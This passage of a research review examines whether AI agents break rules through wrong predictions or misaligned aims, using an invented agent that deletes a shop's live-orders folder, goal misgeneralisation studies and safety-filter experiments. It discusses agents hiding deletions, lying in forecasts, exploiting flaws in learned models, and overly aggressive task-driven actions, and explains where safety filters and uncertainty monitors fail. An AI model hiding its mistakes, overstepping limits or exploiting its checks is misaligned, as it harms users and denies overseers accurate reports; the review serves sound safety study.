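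Reading the reasoning an agent recorded before it acted is quick and often suggests explanations to test, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that drove the choice. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email and gave it a file showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model often added a warning for investors and cited many motives. Removing the ethical content from the file cut the rate of these warnings from 65% to 35%. This was the largest effect of any single change, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

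Repeating the run shows whether the failure is stable. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which recurs, and variance, which differs from run to run. If the agent deletes the folder in only one of 20 identical runs, it probably has no consistent goal of deleting it. A high rate is harder to interpret, because a misleading folder name can fool a well-intentioned agent every time. Repeated runs are more useful if the investigator varies something that should matter to only one kind of agent. For example, a well-intentioned agent that mispredicts the consequences has no reason to delete more folders when it believes nobody will read the log.

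Finally, the investigator can watch what the agent does once the harm is visible. A well-intentioned agent has reason to stop, report the harm and try to undo it. But training that rewards apparent success could teach an agent to hide honest mistakes, and a capable agent with a misaligned goal might report the harm because hiding it would look worse. The warning-shot post adds that an agent may pass up a chance to hide its actions simply because it suspects a test or does not understand the opportunity.

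The table applies the tests to two agents that deleted the shop's folder.

| Test | What the engineers do | Agent that took the folder for a copy | Agent that valued disk space above the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the belief and rerun | Restore the server and add a note that the folder holds the live orders | Leaves the folder alone | Deletes it anyway |
| Ask for a forecast | Make the agent list what each command will destroy | Lists an old copy | Lists the live orders, or lies |
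| Read the reasoning | Read the log of the original run | Calls the folder a spare copy | Mentions the live orders, or gives another reason |
| Repeat the run | Run the agent 20 times from the same starting point | Deletes the folder nearly every time | Deletes the folder nearly every time |
| Watch what follows | Let the agent see the shop's order page fail | Reports the deletion and looks for a backup | Goes on freeing space, or hides the deletion |

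Since each test can mislead in its own way, Aditya and Gerson recommend combining methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Goals and abilities that fail to carry over

Before language-model agents were common, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) drew a related distinction between two ways that agents trained on video games can fail in situations unlike their training. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it acts competently but towards something other than the intended goal.

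Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that scores points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Ward and colleagues later used the case to illustrate their test of intention. The agent kept running to the end even when the coin was directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour.

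Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing how probable an agent's path is if the agent was pursuing some reward and if it was following a fixed routine without a goal. If the path is more probable under the reward explanation, yet the agent scores badly on the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck.

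By that definition, the mistaken agent in the furniture shop could count as a case of goal misgeneralisation, because it competently freed disk space but did badly by the company's standards. Its actions alone do not show that it believed the folder was a copy, so this classification cannot replace the belief tests.

This distinction explains why better prediction can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent with one model that predicts what will happen and another that scores the results. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures, but if the scoring were biased, they could increase goal misgeneralisation, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead tries to correct the goal through training. It proves that goal misgeneralisation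 can persist under training that approximately maximises average reward, but not under training that minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable result. In experiments, existing methods that aim to minimise this shortfall were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that did so.

In some agents, belief and aim may not be separate enough for the counterfactual definition to apply. The CoinRun agent had a critic, a component that estimated future reward during training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so its forecast of reward was false. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The agent's behaviour followed neither the intended goal nor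 the critic, so it is unclear which forecast would need correcting.

### When a belief and an aim are both at fault

The shop's agent could have opened the folder before deleting it. Suppose that looking costs $c$. Deleting without looking has an expected value of $b - qw$. If the agent looks first, it deletes only a real copy, so it can expect $(1-q)b - c$. Looking is therefore worthwhile when

$$c < q(w-b)$$

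With $b = 10$, $w = 1{,}000$, $c = 1$ and a 1% chance that the folder is live, the right-hand side is 9.9, so the agent should look. It might skip the check because it puts the chance at only 0.05%, or because it counts the loss of the orders as only 50. In either case, the agent would have left the folder alone if it had known what was inside, so both violations came from misprediction under the counterfactual definition. But in the second case, the agent didn't know what was inside because it cared too little about the orders to look.

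Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness handles such cases by allowing a probability other than the agent's own. It starts with $\delta$, the amount by which an alternative would have lowered the chance of harm, and reduces this if the alternative was costlier:

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c_{\text{alternative}} - c_{\text{action}},\,0)}{N}$$

The larger $N$ is, the less the cost of a safer action reduces the agent's blameworthiness. The agent thought deletion carried almost no risk, and by that estimate its blameworthiness is close to 0. But suppose it could have read the server's settings, and they would have justified estimating the risk at 90%. With $N = 100$ and a check costing 1, its blameworthiness is then $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 0.89. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue for using the probability the person ought to have had, as with a drunk driver who thought an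 accident unlikely or a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug.

Courts also judge negligence by what a person could have known beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, uses this comparison to argue that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment. An aligned system can cause harm by accident or through effects outside its model, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. If people work out what they intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended and explain every failure as misalignment. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later caused severe harm, judging the system by consequences would make it misaligned in retrospect, even if its action had been reasonable at the time.

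Other evidence can still point to misalignment, such as a record that an agent recognised a violation and continued. An agent can also be at fault for a wrong prediction. The shop's agent could have discovered in seconds that the folder was live, but it could not have known that an engineer would connect a new program to the folder an hour later.

Training can also bias an agent's predictions toward those that raise its score. Suppose an agent is trained on 1,000 folders, 10 of which hold data it must not delete, and is scored only on how many folders it clears. If it recognises all 10 and obeys the rule, it clears 990. If it wrongly predicts that every folder is a copy, it clears all 1,000 and scores higher, so training reinforces the wrong prediction. Each later violation would still come from a wrong prediction, since a correct one would stop the agent. But correcting its belief about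 one folder would not remove the bias. Engineers could test for the bias by asking the agent to assess the same command when another agent proposes it. If it is accurate about other agents' commands but too optimistic about its own, it has the relevant knowledge but does not use it when choosing.

An agent may also foresee a small risk and accept it. With $b = 10$ and $w = 1{,}000$, it deletes a folder whenever it thinks the chance of losing the orders is below 1%. If it estimated 0.5% when the evidence available to it supported 30%, it mispredicted. If 0.5% was right, the loss was bad luck by the agent's own standard. The company might still have wanted a stricter standard, such as counting the loss as 10,000, which would rule out any risk above 0.1%. The agent's weighting would then be misaligned even though it never wanted to lose the orders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models,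 gave a similar explanation for some overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview: the model's drive to finish the task outweighed the risk.

A single loss cannot show whether a 0.5% estimate was right. Over 2,000 deletions with that estimate, the engineers should expect about 10 losses. If they find 60, the agent's estimates were too low. If they find about 10 and consider that too many, they need to change how much risk the agent accepts.

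## Experiments with robots and simulated agents that plan with learned models

The furniture shop's engineers can only infer what their agent predicted and how much it valued the orders, but researchers in model-based reinforcement learning can control both. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the model-based form, it also learns a world model from recorded experience, then plans with the model or practises inside it. The researchers choose the reward and decide what counts as breaking the rule. Because the world model is a separate component, they can change it, or the world it is supposed to predict, without changing the reward or the rule. If violations appear only when the model is wrong, misprediction is the cause.

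Wang and colleagues note that a model's errors affect behaviour differently depending on whether an agent plans with the model or practises inside it. An agent that plans with the model consults it before acting, while one that practised inside it may never consult it again but can keep habits it learned from the model's mistakes.

### An agent that learned to play its own model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case of such habits. In its version of the video game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute of play. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, then trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die in it. Together, the networks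 formed a playable imitation of the game. The researchers trained a small controller only in this imitation, then moved it to the real game.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imitation's monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Moving has neither effect in the real game. The imitation was only approximate and didn't keep even the number of monsters right. Because of the selection effect, training favoured behaviour that took advantage of such errors. The controller also received the imitation's internal variables as input, which made the errors easier to exploit.

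To make this harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the imitation's predictions through a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and compared the controllers' average scores.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
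| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent acting at random scored 210 in the real game. At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit inside the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn from and its score isn't evidence that it found an exploit. A high predicted score and a low real one can result from two different problems, a model that leaves out a danger everywhere or a search that finds the few places where the model leaves it out.

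At a temperature of 1.15, the learned model was harder than the real game, and the controller did better in the real game than it had in the model. Higher temperatures made the model too random for the controller to learn from. The researchers could find the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game, where dying did no harm.

### Charging extra for doubtful predictions

The Doom agent had a goal but no separate rule. Safe reinforcement learning adds a rule by giving the agent a second signal besides reward, called a cost, such as one unit each time a car skids. The agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost under a limit $C$. If it plans with a learned model, it may meet the limit in the model but exceed it in reality.

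Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by raising the predicted cost of any step the model might have wrong. Their method, CAP, requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \bigl(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr] \le C$$

where the model supplies the expectation. Here $c$ is the cost of a step, $u$ estimates the model's error on that step, $\kappa$ sets how heavily this counts, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. They proved that if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's true error, any plan that meets the limit in the model also meets it in reality. The idea is the same as in the $H\varepsilon$ bound, except that the allowance for error varies from step to step.

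The hard part is finding $u$. In a small world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, suppose the agent has tried an action $n$ times in a given state. Ma and colleagues proved that a safe value, with probability $1-\delta$, is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

With 64 squares, four moves and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent would have to try every move in every square about 7,900 times to bring $u$ down to 0.1. A penalty this strict can leave no permitted plan at all, so in practice they used $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjusted $\kappa$ after each episode:

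$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa + \alpha\,(J - C)$$

$J$ is the real cost of the episode and $\alpha$ is a step size. The penalty grows when $J$ is above the cost limit and shrinks when it is below.

The experiment used 100 randomly generated grids of 64 squares. One agent planned with the learned model and no penalty. Another had the same reward and limit but planned with the true transition probabilities. The agent without a penalty broke the limit more often during training than any version with one, but as it gathered data, its behaviour converged on that of the agent with the true model. Since these two agents differed only in their models, the difference in their violations can be attributed almost entirely to misprediction. CAP, with its adjustable penalty, did not break the limit in any of the 100 grids.

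Results on larger tasks were more mixed. Under CAP, a simulated running robot exceeded its speed limit in about 1.7 of 100 training episodes. Two established safe-learning methods that use no world model needed 1,000 episodes to reach similar performance, and their robots exceeded the limit in 108 and 203 of them. In a racing game with a rule against any skidding, the agent trained with CAP broke the rule in about 93 of 200 training episodes.

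In these larger tasks the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so it can't count visits. CAP instead takes $u$ from an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately to make the same prediction, using either the uncertainty they output or their disagreement. If all the networks make the same error with full confidence, that error adds nothing to $u$, and raising $\kappa$ after a violation doesn't help because $\kappa$ only multiplies $u$.

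### Filters that check each action

A safety filter takes a different approach. It lets another program control the robot and steps in only when a proposed action looks dangerous. For robots that see through cameras, researchers often use a latent safety filter. An encoder compresses the images into a latent state $z$, a list of numbers, and a world model predicts the next one, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$. From recordings labelled as safe or failed, a classifier learns a margin $l(z)$ that is negative in a failure. The filter then estimates

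$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, l(z_t)$$

$V$ is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable. The filter allows an action when $V(\hat{z}_{t+1})$ is above a small threshold and otherwise substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

Wrong rules and wrong predictions are harder to tell apart in these experiments than in the grid experiments, because the classifier is learned too. If the classifier mistook a toppled vase for an upright one, the error would be in the filter's rule, not in its prediction. But $V$ also depends on the world model, since the filter learns $V$ from that model's imagined runs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The recordings contained no case of the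 car entering a certain forbidden zone. In imagined runs where the car drove into the zone, it jumped to a safe place instead, and a filter trained on such runs would learn that the zone is harmless.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats any state that the model can't predict reliably as a failure. It trains $K$ networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a probability distribution $f_k$, and measures their disagreement as

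$$u = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(f_k)$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same broad distribution, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the networks agree on the odds of a random event. If each one confidently predicts something different, the first term is much larger than the second. UNISafe then replaces the margin with

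$$\min\{\,l(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\,\}$$

which is negative if the state looks like a failure or if $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$.

To set the threshold $\epsilon$, Seo and colleagues used held-out recordings similar to the training data. For each recording, they found a level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stayed below, then chose an $\epsilon$ above most of these levels. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not guarantee any level of risk recall, because it does not limit how many dangerous predictions go undetected. In one test with the car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with a threshold 0.3 higher.

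In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The researchers ran the same control program from 1,000 starting positions with different filters. An episode was incomplete if time ran out before the arm succeeded or failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
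| LatentSafe, which ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, also counting ordinary randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe, which takes disagreement into account, failed a third less often than LatentSafe, but it still failed in one episode in five. The method in the last row failed slightly less often than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the episodes unfinished. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had collapsed, and UNISafe again failed less often than LatentSafe.

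Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that resembles the training data. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so it may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

### A car that moves faster than its model predicts

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this weakness. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car among obstacles, using steering commands, collision labels and images of the scene. Then they added a slippery region in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The rule against collisions and the steering commands stayed the same, but the model predicted too short a movement for each step, which is an effect error.

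A filter can let a car crash if its model underestimates how far the car moves. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 10 centimetres of movement per step, an obstacle is 60 centimetres ahead, and the car needs five steps to turn away. The filter calculates that the car has six steps and lets it continue. The car actually moves 15 centimetres per step and hits the obstacle after four steps.

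In the run that Cao and Bansal trace, the car enters the slippery region at step 10. LatentSafe, which cannot adapt, collides, and so does UNISafe. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changes when the car speeds up, and it stays below the alarm threshold until impact. Cao and Bansal also mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the slippery region and the normal surface. Every network in the ensemble had learned from runs at normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction.

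A third filter, ACoFi, fails for another reason. It adjusts its threshold by comparing its estimate of an action's safety with an updated estimate:

$$\max(Q - R,\ 0)$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated safety of the action and $R$ is the updated estimate, which is partly based on the value function itself. After the car entered the slippery region, this score stayed at zero for several steps, and the filter even estimated that the car was getting safer. The filter had learned both quantities from the same faulty world model, so the score measured whether its estimates were consistent with each other.

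The fourth filter, Cao and Bansal's own, compared the model's last prediction with what the camera then showed. The gap rose sharply as soon as the car started to slide, the filter stepped in early, and the car steered clear. The comparison is clean because all the filters had the same rule and faced the same change in the world. Only the filter that checked its predictions against the result detected the change. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure a collision rate.

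### Caution based on observed errors

At each step, Cao and Bansal's filter computes the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one it infers from the new image:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

For the next action, it considers every latent state within a certain radius of the prediction and uses the worst:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{z}\, V(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})$$

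The filter sets the radius $q_{t+1}$ from recent errors. If 80% of them were smaller than some value, using that value as the radius should cover about 80% of future errors. The cap $q_{\max}$ stops the filter from guarding against states that could never occur. When the filter has just started and has recorded few errors, it uses the full cap as the radius.

Errors may change during a run, so the filter also adjusts the share it tries to cover. It keeps a permitted miss rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at a target $\alpha$ and changes after every step:

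$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The term $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With the published settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each success raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss, so the filter's target miss rate is 20%.

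Cao and Bansal prove a guarantee about these misses. For a run of $T$ steps that resembles the calibration runs, the share of steps whose error exceeds the capped radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. The two extra settings, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, come from choosing the cap. In their robot-arm simulation these were 0.1 and 0.05. For a run of 100 steps the bound is then $0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17$, so errors could exceed the radius on 47% of the steps without contradicting the guarantee. It also concerns prediction errors and not accidents, and it can fail if the filter's own interventions lead the robot into situations that the calibration runs did not include.

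The method's measured behaviour is better evidence for it than this bound. In the simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 runs, of which 1,286 failed. When the model's only errors were those it made naturally, the new filter had the fewest failures of any method tested and a success rate comparable to the others. LatentSafe tended to intervene only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

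The researchers then made the model worse by changing the length of its time step or feeding it images two or four steps old. The new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi, though it left more episodes incomplete than before. It often moved the arm back to safety, and the control program, which had never trained for such interruptions, then failed to resume the task. UNISafe had the fewest failures. It used the same kind of score that had stayed too low for the slippery car, but for the arm the score was too high, and UNISafe classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm kept stalling.

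A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of the failing runs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi mostly failed to prevent the miss, while UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many runs. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. UNISafe's networks made similar predictions from the stale images.

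A filter of this kind must detect a prediction error before the harm occurs. The car slid for several steps before it reached the obstacle, which gave the filter time to detect the error. If the first wrong prediction causes the harm, the only protection is the filter's initial level of caution.

### When models are wrong together

Researchers disagree about how often a model's own uncertainty will reveal its errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that errors mostly occur where training data are thin, and that simple signals can detect them. They trained a model on video from 200 simulated tasks and computed three signals: how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again, how much a prediction shifts while the model is still computing it, and how much repeated predictions differ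 when they start from different random noise. On 9,000 new sequences from the same tasks, each signal's correlation with prediction quality was about 0.80 in magnitude.

They also used a signal to decide what data to collect next. On ten tasks the model had never seen, 50 extra runs per task raised its average score from 0.276 to 0.325. For comparison, random actions scored 0.118 and data from expert controllers gave 0.362. So if an error comes from a gap in the data, engineers can often find the gap and fill it.

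Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that an ensemble's disagreement can fall while the prediction error grows. They tested a widely used type of world model that predicts latent states from images, having it predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated tasks without new images. When a run began in an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement started high and quickly dropped to normal, while the predicted position of the robot's body kept moving further from the true one.

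Berger and colleagues suggest that the predictions drift towards states that were common in training. A robot might be off balance while its model predicts a return to a normal run, and the networks' predictions agree because each network was trained on thousands of normal runs. In these tasks, the common states also tended to score highly, so the model overestimated the reward. They treat the drift as an observation that still needs a formal explanation, but they measured the falling disagreement between networks and the inflated rewards across five training runs of each task.

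These findings are compatible, because a signal can identify bad predictions well in general and still weaken over a long plan. Hansen and Wang compared short 24-frame sequences with each other, while Berger and colleagues followed the signal within single imagined runs as the horizon grew. Neither study covers the case of the slippery car, where training data were plentiful but the world had changed since they were collected.

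*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a planner in a driving simulator that avoided all 28 obstacles when the researchers gave it their coordinates, and none when it had to rely on its own model. The model's current state contained the information about the obstacles, but that information faded from its predictions of the future. Ensemble disagreement was barely better than chance at detecting the obstacles, scoring 0.52 where chance is 0.5. Supplying the missing facts was enough to restore safe driving, so the failure meets the counterfactual test for a misprediction.

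Prediction errors may also be biased toward underestimating harm. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested video-prediction models on cases built from real incident reports and safety manuals. The models often left out the severe outcomes of hazardous actions or showed them as milder than they would be. The models in an ensemble could therefore all predict that nothing bad will happen.

### What caution costs

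When a model's output doesn't reliably indicate its errors, a safety filter can compensate by blocking more actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how much this caution restricts safe actions. A filter receives only the latent state and the proposed action. If the encoder maps a safe situation and a dangerous one to the same latent state, the filter can block an action in the dangerous situation only by also blocking it in the safe one.

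To measure this, they sorted recorded actions into cells, each holding similar latent states and similar actions. If cell $j$ holds $a_j$ safe cases and $b_j$ dangerous ones, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

or the share of safe cases that have a dangerous one in the same cell. Suppose there are 100 safe cases, and 30 of them share a cell with a single dangerous case. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all 30 to stop the one, so the overlap is 30%. Mootz and colleagues proved that no such filter can refuse a smaller share than $D_0$ and still catch every recorded danger. A filter that can make different decisions within a cell may do better.

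In one experiment, a planner pushed a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appeared at a random place. The experiment compared filters that read latent states from three sources: the planner's own world model, a world model also trained on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Each filter was calibrated to accept 2% of dangerous actions.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
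|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other filters also prevented most collisions, but largely by stopping the ball.

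The planner's world model received images that showed the block, but its encoder left the block out of the latent state. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on this latent state did not distinguish between the scenes in any pair. It refused the push in both scenes for 484 pairs and accepted it in both for 116.

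This also shows that a filter can meet an overall guarantee and still be weak against one kind of hazard. The filter accepted about 2% of all dangerous actions, as intended, but 15% of those in which the block was the danger. The overall rate stayed low because the filter caught nearly all the others. A company that knew only the 2% figure would not know about this weakness.

Stricter settings made the filters refuse more safe actions. When only 0.2% of dangerous actions were let through, the filter using the planner's world model refused 67% of safe ones, compared with 28% for the filter using the separate encoder. When 20% were let through, each refused about 4%. These figures come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, whereas a planner chooses its actions, so the selection effect could push the real rate of accepted dangerous actions above the calibrated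 rate.

### From the laboratory to the world

These experiments are better evidence that wrong predictions cause violations than of how often they do. Cao and Bansal chose how much faster the car would move and how old the images would be, so their failure rates depend on those choices. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence about a model's predictions, its plans, a system's behaviour and the system's record in operation. The filter experiments go as far as testing behaviour, in simulation or on a laboratory bench, but none of them counts accidents in ordinary use.

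The researchers also knew every hazard in advance. Someone had labelled the fallen vase and the collision with the block, or at least decided that they counted as failures. A filter for a company's server would need examples of every kind of data loss, including kinds that nobody has seen yet.

Laboratory tasks also usually offer a safe way out. The ball in the maze could brake, and in all 2,500 runs that Mootz and colleagues checked, it came to rest and touched nothing afterwards, whereas a car on a motorway can't always stop safely. Apart from the monsters in Doom, hardly anything in these tests acted on its own, so they provide much more evidence about state errors and effect errors than about errors about others.

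The remedies also require an explicit prediction. A robot's filter can calculate the prediction error by subtracting the predicted state from the observed one, but most language-model agents don't output a prediction that could be compared with the result.

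## Tests of whether language-model agents foresee what their actions do

Researchers can make a language model state a forecast by asking for one. They give it a state $s_t$, such as the text of a web page, and an action $a_t$, such as a click on a button, and have it predict the next state. Then they perform the action, or look up a recording of it, and compare the prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ with what actually followed. The strictest score is exact match, the share of $N$ predictions that equal the real next state:

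$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{s}^{(i)}_{t+1} = s^{(i)}_{t+1}\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Exact match gives a wrong time stamp the same weight as a missing folder, so a low score may reflect harmless errors. A model with a high score, like one with a low average error, can still make a few dangerous errors. The score is also based on what a model predicts when asked, and the model may not consider all of those consequences when it acts.

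In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on web agents. They took 100 user instructions from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and recorded people carrying them out. They then showed four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a page and the correct action, and asked them to choose between the true next page and a similar-looking page from the same session. The models chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%, and people did far better than the models.

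In a companion test, the models had to pick the correct action from ten candidates. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to. Its aims were the same in both conditions, so the 20-point difference measures how much accuracy it lost by not foreseeing results. Even when it saw the true results, it chose wrongly 27% of the time.

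### Accuracy by environment and horizon

Those models are long out of date, and later work shows that accuracy depends heavily on the setting. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models in five text-based environments. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both the next state and whether the task had succeeded. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model, with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions from each environment.

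| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

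The near-perfect scores come from the two environments where the model received a full description of the starting state, which removes most state errors. The zeros are partly due to the scoring, which requires a prediction to match the tool's output exactly, even though a software tool can return almost any text. The ranking is still discouraging for an agent on a company's server, whose work resembles the tool calls more than the household game. Accuracy on tool calls was still rising after 160,000 training examples, more examples than the furniture shop is likely to have.

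To test longer horizons, Li and colleagues let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they acted directly in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, this ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to make up the shop's search results. When runs began with real search results, the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. So most of that agent's shortfall came from missing information about the shop's contents, not from wrong predictions of what a click does.

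The model also predicted less well for agents unlike the one it had learned from. In SciWorld, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the model was trained only on GPT-4o's runs, and 0.81 when it was trained on the same amount of data from four different agents. Recordings of competent agents probably also contain few forbidden actions, so a model trained on them would be least reliable at predicting what those actions do, and these are the predictions that matter most for following rules.

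WebShop also has an irreversible step, because a purchase ends the task. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the model predicted success. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with at most two such checks, but only to 26% with up to 50. GPT-5 gained about two points from two checks and almost nothing from 50, though GPT-4o kept improving. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations the model predicts badly. The selection effect could also contribute, since the agent can keep proposing purchases until one passes.

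### What other people will do

In all five of these environments, nothing happens unless the agent acts. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in predicting other actors with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players write orders in secret and the orders take effect together. The models predicted the next board either from everyone's orders or from the agent's own orders alone. The table gives exact-match scores for all phases and, in brackets, for movement phases, where orders most often collide.

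| Model | Everyone's orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, no special training | 40.5% (10.1%) | 7.5% (1.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,000 examples | 65.1% (30.8%) | 20.8% (1.8%) |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 320,000 examples | 93.8% (87.7%) | 24.4% (1.9%) |

With 16 times as much data, the trained model learned what orders do but almost nothing about which orders the other players would give in movement phases. Much of that may be impossible to learn. Ni and colleagues also used DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, to guess the others' orders, then ran those orders through the game's rules engine. This predicted the exact board in 0.1% of movement phases. No forecaster can be expected to name the exact board that will follow, but these models each output a single board without indicating how many others were possible.

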